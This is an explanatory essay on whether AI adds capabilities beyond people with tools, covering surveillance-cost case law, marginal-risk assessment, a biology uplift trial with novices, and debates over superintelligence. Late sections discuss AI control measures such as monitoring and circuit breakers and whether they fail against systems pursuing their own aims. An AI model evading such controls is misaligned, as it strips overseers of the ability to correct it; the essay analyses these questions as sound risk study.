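The comparison between technology and a team of people was explicit in the U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Jones* (2012). Federal agents had attached a GPS tracker to the car of Antoine Jones, a suspected drug trafficker, and recorded its movements for 28 days without a valid warrant. The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches, but the Court had held in *United States v. Knotts* (1983) that a driver on public roads has no reasonable expectation of privacy in his movements, since anyone may watch him drive by.

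All nine justices agreed that the agents had carried out a search but disagreed about why. The majority opinion, by Justice Antonin Scalia, relied on the fact that the agents had physically attached the tracker to the car. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for four justices, relied on how long the tracking lasted. Before computers, he wrote, the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Following a car for four weeks would have taken a large team of agents, several vehicles and perhaps an aircraft, so the police would have done it only in an unusually important investigation. People could therefore reasonably expect that nobody would do it to them.

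Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who joined the majority but wrote separately, did not find the dedicated-analyst argument decisive, even though the government might have learned the same things by lawful conventional surveillance. She wrote that because GPS tracking is cheap and secret, it escapes two ordinary checks on the police, which are their limited resources and the hostility of the community.

None of the justices gave figures, but *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) estimates that an FBI agent costs $50 an hour, including benefits, and that following a car covertly takes five agents in five cars. The paper's other methods include a beeper (a radio transmitter that two agents follow from a nearby car) and a request to the suspect's phone company.

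| Method | Cost for 28 days | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Five cars | $184,800 | $275 |
| One car and a beeper | $70,760 | $105 |
| GPS tracker | $240 | $0.36 |
| Phone company (Sprint, the cheapest) | $30 | $0.04 |

These figures cover only the running costs of collecting the locations. They leave out the price of the equipment and the time agents spend studying the results, so they probably overstate the saving for a whole investigation. Even so, the difference between $184,800 and $240 is hard to dismiss. The beeper saves money but still requires two agents on duty day and night. GPS requires agents only to install and remove the tracker, which takes four hours of their time in total.

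Bankston and Soltani use these figures to propose a rule of thumb that a new technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs at most a tenth as much as the old one. The beeper cuts the cost of following a car by a factor of only 2.6, so their rule fits the Court's tolerance of beepers in *Knotts*. The GPS tracker is nearly 300 times cheaper than the beeper. They admit the choice of ten is somewhat arbitrary but think judges need a measure that doesn't depend on guessing what the public expects.

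Their rule is about police surveillance, but the comparison it requires is also useful for judging AI. If an investigator needs three hours per account, Lermen and colleagues' agent easily passes the tenfold mark. If an investigator needs half an hour, it passes at $1 a profile but not at $4. A court or regulator using such a rule would need to know how long investigators take, which nobody has measured.

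In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), five of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held that the government had carried out a search when it obtained Timothy Carpenter's past locations from his phone companies. Chief Justice John Roberts noted how cheap and easy such tracking is compared with traditional methods. A team of officers, however large, also could not have done the same thing, because officers can't go back and follow someone before they suspected him. The phone companies had already recorded Carpenter's movements, along with everybody else's.

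The law has probably changed again since then. SCOTUSblog's page on *Carpenter v. United States* lists an August 2026 article headlined "The Supreme Court expands protections for digital data – now what?" The Fourth Amendment restricts only the government, so none of these rulings would stop a private company or a stalker from using an AI agent to identify people.

### Does efficiency make a lawful act unlawful?

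A serious counterargument is that if an officer may lawfully follow a car, it seems strange that she should break the law by following it more cheaply. The Court took this view in *Knotts*, refusing to equate police efficiency with a breach of the Constitution. A rule against efficiency would also let the police use a method while it was wasteful and forbid it once they became good at it, even though a cheaper method may solve more crimes and take fewer officers away from other work.

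Scalia raised a related difficulty in *Jones*. The Court's earlier cases suggested that the police could lawfully watch Jones with the large team Alito had described. Scalia left open whether doing the same electronically would be unconstitutional. Alito had written that the agents surely crossed the line before the end of the fourth week, without explaining why four weeks was too long. Scalia asked how judges should treat two days' monitoring of someone suspected of selling stolen electronics, or six months' monitoring of a suspected terrorist.

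Bankston and Soltani reply that they welcome efficient policing but object to a sudden and very large increase in police power with no new legal limits to prevent abuse. Their tenfold rule provides the line Scalia demanded, though where that line falls is arbitrary.

The disagreement is easier to judge if a single act of surveillance is considered separately from a whole programme. The defenders of efficiency are right that watching one car for an afternoon is no more intrusive when it is done cheaply. But a cheap method makes it possible to watch every car. In 2007 the federal judge Richard Posner considered the suggestion that mass GPS tracking would be merely an efficient alternative to "hiring another 10 million police officers" to follow every vehicle. At Bankston and Soltani's estimate of about $131,000 a year for an agent, those officers would cost about $1.3 trillion a year. No government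 would hire them, so it had never mattered that doing so would be lawful. Even the justices in *Knotts* said that different principles might apply if the police could watch any citizen around the clock.

The same is true outside the law. Employers have long been able to look up one job applicant's old forum posts. If a cheap agent lets every employer do this to every applicant, people will start to write differently online, even though no single search is worse than before.

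### What AI adds to existing tools

A low price matters less if the alternative was already cheap. People who assess the dangers of AI therefore often apply a marginal-risk test, which compares the danger with the AI system to the danger from the internet and other existing tools. This test turns the dedicated-analyst argument into a measurement of how much more often, or how much more successfully, people do something with the system than without it, rather than whether a person could have done it.

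A rough way to write the danger is

expected harm = A × p × h

Here *A* is the number of attempts, *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds and *h* is the harm done by a success. The marginal risk is the expected harm with the AI system minus the expected harm without it. The system can raise the expected harm by making each attempt more likely to succeed or by making attempts cheap enough for many more people to try. In the pseudonym case, *p* might be the same for an agent as for a skilled investigator, while *A* becomes a hundred times larger.

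Lermen and colleagues did compare AI with existing software. In 2008 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov had shown how to match anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews. Lermen and colleagues adapted that method to search about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles. When both methods were set so that 99% of their matches would be right, the older one found 0.1% of the owners and the AI method found 45.1%. The test was easier than a real search because every profile had a matching account in the pool, but AI clearly adds a great deal to the older software here. How much it adds to a person with a search engine is still unknown.

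The answer depends heavily on what the AI system is compared with. Lermen and colleagues published partly because they expected their paper to add little risk, since the models they used are already widely available. That is reasonable if the baseline is a world that already has those models, but the same abilities add a lot compared with the world before language models. They also withheld their code and exact prompts, which suggests they thought publishing the full method would still have made some difference.

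The choice of starting point matters for AI companies too. Suppose a company compares each new model with its previous one and each time finds that the danger has grown by 20%, which it considers tolerable. After five models, the danger is about two and a half times what it was at the start. To detect this cumulative growth, assessors can compare each model with a fixed baseline, such as the internet without any language models, as well as with last year's tools.

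### A trial with 153 novices

The marginal-risk test has so far supported the objection in one important case. Language models do very well on written biology tests, and many people have worried that they could help someone with no training make a dangerous virus. A sceptic can reply that the instructions were already available in textbooks, papers and videos, and that the hard part is the laboratory work.

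Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group, of 76 people, could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. Everyone had the same four-hour lesson in using language models beforehand.

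The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work through tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked alone, without instructions from the staff. The people who assessed their samples did not know which group each came from.

Four of the 77 participants with language models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, the trial's main measure, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial found no sign that the models helped people finish, but it could not rule out a considerable effect. If the true rate without language models is 6.6%, the interval puts the rate with them between about 1.6% and 17%.

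The interval is so wide because only nine people finished. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% would finish without language models and 40.4% with them. The biology experts and superforecasters they surveyed expected 12% and 27%. Both predictions were too high for both groups, and in both the success rate more than doubled with the models. On this measure, a sceptic who said that the models would make little difference would have been closer to the result than the experts.

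Other results in the trial were more favourable to the models. In the easiest core task, growing cells, 68.8% of people with access to the models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (p = 0.059). They also succeeded about six days sooner on average. In an analysis they had not planned, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often suggested the wrong genetic sequences and materials for a DNA assembly task. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful source.

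More than half of the internet group grew cells without AI, although the researchers had expected this to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. This result gives sceptics a kind of evidence they need and seldom have, because it counts what people did with existing tools at the same time and under the same conditions as the test of AI.

The trial supports the fairly narrow conclusion that mid-2025 models did not turn many novices into competent virologists within eight weeks. It doesn't show what newer models would do, or how much any model helps people who already have training. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. They supplied the laboratory and materials, so the trial also leaves out obstacles that someone acting alone would face with or without AI.

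The trial also measured mainly *p*, the chance that an attempt succeeds. The researchers recruited all 153 people and paid them to attend, so the trial can't show whether language models would lead more people to try. One small clue is that people with the models were more likely to start the optional tasks. They also had the higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. If this kind of help mainly makes it easier to start, its effect outside the laboratory might appear first in the number of people who try, and only later, if at all, in the share who succeed.

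## Judging forecasts about stronger AI systems

Some people extend the dedicated-analyst argument to future AI systems, predicting that none will ever do something that people with good tools could not. No one can test this prediction yet by holding a contest against such a system or counting the hours its work would take a person. But readers can examine the premises behind the prediction and ask what would change its supporters' minds.

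### People as universal explainers

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a founder of quantum computing, made the most ambitious case for the prediction in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. He restated it in *David Deutsch*, an interview for Dwarkesh Patel's podcast.

1. Brains are universal computers, so their hardware limits thinking only through speed and memory.
2. People can increase both as far as any other being can, by using the same technology.
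3. If people could not understand something for any other reason, part of the world would be inexplicable, and nobody has given a good reason to believe that.
4. Therefore people can understand anything that an AI system can.

In *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, readers debate passages from the book, including Deutsch's reply to the astrophysicist Martin Rees. Rees speculated that some of reality may be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that if Rees means brains are too slow or too small, computers can help, just as pencil and paper have for centuries. If Rees means anything else, he is proposing a realm that only superhumans can explain, which Deutsch thinks is no better than believing in the goddess Persephone. Deutsch also guesses that any true AI, unlike a chatbot that imitates people, would be a universal explainer, able to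 explain the same range of things as a human.

A more modest version is common in online arguments about AI risk. Its supporters hold that the only concepts a bright, motivated person can't grasp are those too large to keep in mind at once, and that people can overcome this limit with notes and computers. On this view, a superintelligence would resemble a very clever person with a faster brain and a larger memory. Some add that the extra speed may not help much. If each step of a plan doubles the number of possibilities to search, a system a million times faster than a person can look only about 20 steps further ahead. But 20 steps could be decisive, since a chess player who reliably sees three moves further than the opponent will usually win.

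Premise 1 can't support the conclusion alone, because running a program, as the clerk did with the language model, is different from understanding it. One participant in the online discussion says that as a small child he could have learned to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic, but he would not have known why he was doing it or been able to work out the rules again if he forgot them. He accepts that a future version of himself with added brain hardware might understand anything, but that future self still could not explain it all to him today.

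Deutsch doesn't equate computing with explaining, so he needs premise 3, which is the weakest of the three. It conflates "explicable" with "explicable by people". The world could be fully explicable to some beings and only partly to others, as it is now for people and chimpanzees. Deutsch replies that chimpanzees don't explain anything, and that the ability arrived in people in a single jump. When Patel asked what could falsify his view that all interesting problems are soluble, Deutsch said that no experiment could. He argues that anyone who claims a limit must explain why it exists. Rees hasn't done so, which is a reason to doubt the limit he claims, but it doesn't prove that people have no limit.

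### Where universality begins

In an American literacy survey, between 21% and 24% of adults scored at the lowest level, where people can't find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip. Patel pressed Deutsch on whether these adults could have created the theory of quantum computing.

Deutsch thought that a difficulty so common must come from what people have learned, not from their brains. He compared people who have this difficulty to someone who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work. He said they could learn quantum computing in a different culture. He guessed that even an ape's brain could hold a human mind if someone could rewire it neuron by neuron. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he similarly writes that our ancestors were "barely people" for most of our species' history, and that their brains were not to blame.

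Patel objected that identical twins raised in different families have very similar IQs (a correlation of 0.8), which suggests that brains matter. Deutsch suggested that adoptive parents might respond, without noticing, to some trait that nobody has measured. He meant only to show that the evidence allows other explanations. But he would hardly accept it if Rees used an unidentified trait to explain a limit on human understanding.

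The exchange leaves Deutsch with a problem wherever he sets the threshold for being a universal explainer. If nearly everyone qualifies, universality predicts very little about what someone will achieve in a lifetime, because it applies both to Deutsch and to a person who can't add up a deposit slip. If only some people qualify, modest differences between brains can determine what a person is able to understand, and it would be hard to rule out further differences of this kind between the cleverest people and anything more intelligent.

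If the threshold is low, Deutsch and Nick Bostrom could both be right. Bostrom's quality superintelligence does things that people cannot do in practice. Most adults will never contribute to quantum computing, even if they could in principle, and a future system could be as far ahead of the best physicists as those physicists are of most adults. Deutsch's claim could still be true, but it would not help the physicists compete with the system.

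### Chollet's argument from civilisation

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming tool Keras, argues against the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which an AI system designs a better one, which designs a better one still, until people are far behind. In his essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, dated 27 November 2017 on his web page, he argues from what people have built together. His argument can be set out in four steps.

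1. What a mind can do depends on its body, upbringing, tools and surroundings.
2. Most human problem-solving ability lies in what people share, such as books, mathematics, computers and science.
3. A better brain therefore adds little by itself, which is why people with exceptionally high IQs don't have correspondingly exceptional power.
4. So no single AI system will outrun civilisation, although many AI systems will contribute to it.

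Chollet imagines a gifted person 10,000 years ago who never learned to read and whose language had fewer than 5,000 words. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) similarly distinguishes intelligence, which belongs to an individual, from "techne", a broader ability to solve problems using technology.

Eliezer Yudkowsky answered Chollet point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). His main counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games. In three days it surpassed all the knowledge of Go that people had built up over many generations. So it is false as a general rule that one system can't get much further than civilisation. If the rule holds for science or AI design, Yudkowsky wants to know what makes those problems different.

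A fair reply is that Go has fixed rules and a computer can play millions of games in three days, but it can't run millions of drug trials in that time. Yudkowsky accepts that any system needs some experience of the world, but he sees no proof that this need would slow it down much. He calls it a fallacy to infer that something is safe because it is limited, and gives the example of a supernova, which isn't infinitely hot but would kill a person standing near it even in a fireproof suit.

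He also rejects drawing conclusions about clever machines from clever people. All human brains have nearly the same design, so the differences between them are weak evidence about a brain a hundred times larger or a million times faster. The fact that the smartest chimpanzees have not built rockets doesn't show that people can't reach the Moon. Aaronson, who found some of the criticisms in Chollet's essay valuable, answered the remark about exceptional people by naming von Neumann, Newton and Einstein.

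Chollet's first premise also relies on the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no method of solving problems beats chance when averaged over every possible problem. Yudkowsky replies with a rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule puts the chance of heads on the next toss at

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next flip a 151/227 chance of heads, or about 67%. The rule adapts to a coin with any bias. It would do no better than guessing if every sequence of heads and tails were equally likely, but the real world is full of patterns. If heads and tails strictly alternate, the rule keeps giving heads a chance of about one half, while a person soon spots the pattern. The person is therefore a more general problem-solver than the rule, although neither beats chance on every possible problem.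 The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't show that people are the most general problem-solvers possible.

Chollet and Yudkowsky disagree most usefully about speed. Chollet wrote that human brains have never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers who think 1,000 times as fast but have to do all their experiments on computers, and guesses that their field might advance 50 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, that would mean researchers originally spent only about 2% of their time waiting for things that faster thinking doesn't speed up. If the share were 20%, the field would advance about 5 times as fast, which would still fit ten years of research into two. Neither man measured this share, which matters more to the forecast than whether intelligence belongs to a person or to a culture.

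### Comparing AI with people who use AI

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor agree with Chollet about tools but draw a different conclusion. They accept that AI capabilities will probably increase indefinitely. Their argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay has roughly these steps.

1. The thing to worry about is power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, and not intelligence.
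2. People have become vastly more powerful through knowledge and tools, while their biology has hardly changed.
3. AI is another tool that people can use.
4. So AI should be compared with people who use AI, and it will not be meaningfully more capable than they are.

The AI Futures Project, a group that expects very fast AI progress and to which Scott Alexander contributes, wrote in a long reply that it sees no reason to place the limit of possible performance at the human level, or to assume that there is a single human level. An observer in 1980 might have thought professional pundits were the limit in forecasting. Later observers might have chosen the best individual forecasters, then teams of them, then teams with software. The group compares treating the current record as the limit to learning that the fastest person runs at 25 miles an hour and concluding that this is the speed of light.

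The group also recommends a 2017 parody by Garfinkel and colleagues, *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines*, which adapts the usual objections to superintelligence to argue that no machine can be larger than a person. People can say that a jumbo jet is bigger than a human being even though size is hard to define. For example, a snake can be 40 feet long and six inches wide, and a person standing on a train is in a sense larger than the train.

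The example of the person on the train shows what can go wrong with step 4. A person who uses an AI system can always copy its answer. If she copies whenever she has nothing better, she will never do worse than the system alone, however capable it becomes. The claim that AI won't outdo people who use AI is then true by definition. Narayanan and Kapoor nearly grant this for chess, where they say a person paired with a program can hardly do better than defer to it.

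| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| AI alone against people with other tools | Whether people could have matched the AI system |
| People using AI against AI alone | What the people still add |
| People using AI against people with other tools | How much the AI system helps |

The dedicated-analyst argument needs the first comparison. Once the AI system does most of the work, a good result by people using it is almost no evidence of whether they could have achieved that result without it.

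The Bun port shows how small the human share of the work can already be. If Jarred Sumner had supervised his copies of the model for 16 hours a day over the 11 days, he would have worked 176 hours, about 1% of the most the copies could have worked combined. To read more than half a million lines in that time, he would have had to read almost one line a second without a break, so he relied on automatic checks. He was plainly in charge, but that is no evidence that he could have done the port by hand.

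Narayanan and Kapoor care more about who is in charge than about who does the work, and their comparison is more useful on the question of control. A company's owner can direct engineers more skilled than she is if she can tell good work from bad and stop the bad. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer audits, monitoring, strict limits on what a system can access, and circuit breakers that halt it automatically to having a person approve every action. They expect that person either to start approving actions without checking them or to lose out to less careful competitors.

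The AI Futures Project supports such controls while AI systems are close to the human level, but doubts they would work much beyond it. In ordinary computer security, people assume that their own software, such as a spam filter, won't deliberately help an attacker. An intelligence agency can't assume this about its staff, so it also tries to make sure they are loyal. Which comparison fits future AI systems depends on whether they will pursue aims of their own, and we can't learn that from what people can do with tools.

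### The chimpanzee and the helicopter

People usually judge a forecast about stronger AI systems by whether they can think of a way it could come true. In his Astral Codex Ten post on GeoGuessr, Alexander explains why some people distrust that test. A chimpanzee that climbs a tree might feel safe from humans, because it could never predict arrows, ladders, chainsaws or helicopters. A superintelligence might likewise have plans that no person would think of.

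He also reports a good reply, which is that the step from chimpanzee to human may have been a one-time gain because people can imagine far more than they can build. For example, many people have written stories about starships, though nobody can build one. If a much smarter being built one, people would be impressed but not baffled.

The reply works better for results than for methods. One of MIRI's examples, from Yudkowsky's answer to Chollet, is an air conditioner shown to someone in 1517. That person could easily have imagined a cool house in summer, but would not have recognized a design for an air conditioner with a compressor as a way to cool one, because nobody then knew how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure. An unfamiliar plan could therefore succeed even if the people watching had already imagined its result.

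The example also supports Deutsch. A patient teacher could have explained the machine to a clever person in 1517, perhaps within a few weeks. People can often understand a method they could not have foreseen. Understanding it later may be enough for science but too late to block an attack.

Alexander felt calmer when he looked back at o3's guesses, because the model seemed to use clues that people can follow, such as plants, rock and the colour of the sky. He wasn't sure whether this was a saner view or just how surprises always feel once they are over. One way to find out is to write down, before a new system appears, which results would be surprising and which methods might produce them. If later systems keep succeeding by methods on the list, there is less reason to fear that stronger systems will use methods people can't foresee.

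### From human reach to danger

The dedicated-analyst argument can also support worries about AI. Groups of skilled people can already do enormous harm if they have enough time and money. They usually don't, partly because few people have the skills, fewer want to do harm, and a large group is slow, expensive and hard to hide. An AI system that was fast, cheap and easy to copy would remove several of these obstacles, even if it could do only what such people can do.

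A thousand copies of an AI system, each working day and night at ten times a person's speed, would do almost 50,000 person-years of work in a year. Some of that work would be wasted, because not all tasks can be divided and copies of one model may share the same blind spots. But even a small fraction of it would equal the work of a large organisation, and no one would have to be persuaded to take part.

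Even if AI systems turn out to be limited to what people can do, they could still do great harm, so Deutsch's universality offers little reassurance. He told Patel that an artificial general intelligence would have the whole human range, including the capacity to be good or evil. He also said that denying that people could destroy themselves would contradict the universality of the human mind.

The main reply is that defenders would have the same systems. Deutsch thinks creative, open societies invent protections faster than their enemies invent weapons. He points out that people are much safer than they used to be, and that they would now raise taxes to deal with an asteroid that would once have ended the species. Patel read him an answer from the economist Tyler Cowen, who doubted that this would last because destroying things costs so much less than building them.

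Defenders face a harder task if serious attacks become easy to attempt, because more attempts make it more likely that at least one succeeds. Suppose each attempt has one chance in 10,000 of succeeding. With 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1%. With 10,000 attempts, it is 63%. To bring it back to 1%, defenders would have to make each attempt a hundred times less likely to succeed. They may manage this in software, where one repair protects every user, but it is much harder where every building or person needs separate protection.

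Another reply is that real-world constraints slow everyone down. Narayanan and Kapoor note in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because developers could not let them learn by crashing. They add that much of what organisations know is not written down, and that societies won't permit unlimited experiments on people. The AI Futures Project objects that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the long delay may reflect how inefficiently current systems learn. It also argues that the least cautious users set the pace of adoption, and cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without waiting for their hospitals.

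These limits protect against some dangers more than others. Safety rules slow a hospital but not a criminal, who needs nobody's approval. Physical obstacles apply more equally, since a criminal who wants to grow a virus still needs a laboratory, materials and practical skill. The trial with novices suggests how much those matter. The argument from human reach to danger is therefore most convincing for harms that someone can cause entirely through a computer, such as fraud, surveillance or attacks on software.

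### What would count against each view

No experiment could refute Deutsch's broad claim, but he also makes predictions that could fail. He told Patel that a program without general intelligence might find profitable trades but could never have come up with the smartphone. He would be wrong if an AI system that he would not call a general intelligence invented something comparable.

| View | Evidence against it |
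|---|---|
| People can understand anything an AI system can | Specialists with good teaching, computers and decades of study still can't follow an explanation that AI systems use successfully to make new discoveries |
| A superintelligence would differ from people only in speed and memory | People with ample time and tools keep failing at one kind of concept, however small the pieces |
| Civilisation, and not any single system, drives progress (Chollet) | An AI system cut off from new human research improves its successors faster than the rest of the field improves its own |
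| AI won't be meaningfully more capable than people using it (Narayanan and Kapoor) | In many fields besides games, people add nothing to an AI system's results or make them worse |
| The human level is no barrier (Yudkowsky, AI Futures Project) | In field after field, AI systems stall near the level of the best people despite far more computing power and better methods |
| Stronger systems will use methods nobody foresees | System after system succeeds only by methods that people had listed beforehand |
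| Human-level ability is dangerous once it is cheap and copied | Capable systems spread widely and attacks multiply, but serious harm does not increase |

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has proposed a test relevant to the first of these. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Altman asked Deutsch what he would think if a future GPT-8 solved quantum gravity and could explain why it had chosen that problem and how it found the answer. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence. On his view, though, GPT-8 would then be another universal explainer, with the same range as people. Physicists would still have to try to understand the theory to learn anything about human reach.

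72news.ru's *Физик описал антиутопию будущего науки из-за ИИ* (2026) relays an extract from a book by the science journalist Grace Huckins in which Mario Krenn, a physicist at the University of Tübingen, predicts that computers will soon produce solutions in physics that physicists can no longer understand. He finds this unacceptable because the whole aim of physics is to understand things from first principles. But he thinks tools, perhaps AI systems themselves, could break such solutions into pieces small enough for people to follow.

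Been Kim of Google DeepMind tested whether people could learn new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the game. She picked out several concepts that AlphaZero used and that were new to people, and checked that a weaker program could learn them. She then showed grandmasters positions in which AlphaZero had applied them. The grandmasters got better at solving such positions, and their comments suggested that they partly understood what the program was doing. This mildly supports Deutsch, since the best human players could understand some of what a much stronger player had discovered. Kim points out that chess puzzles have no obvious counterpart in science, where a researcher who could solve a problem but not explain the method to colleagues would probably not be satisfied.
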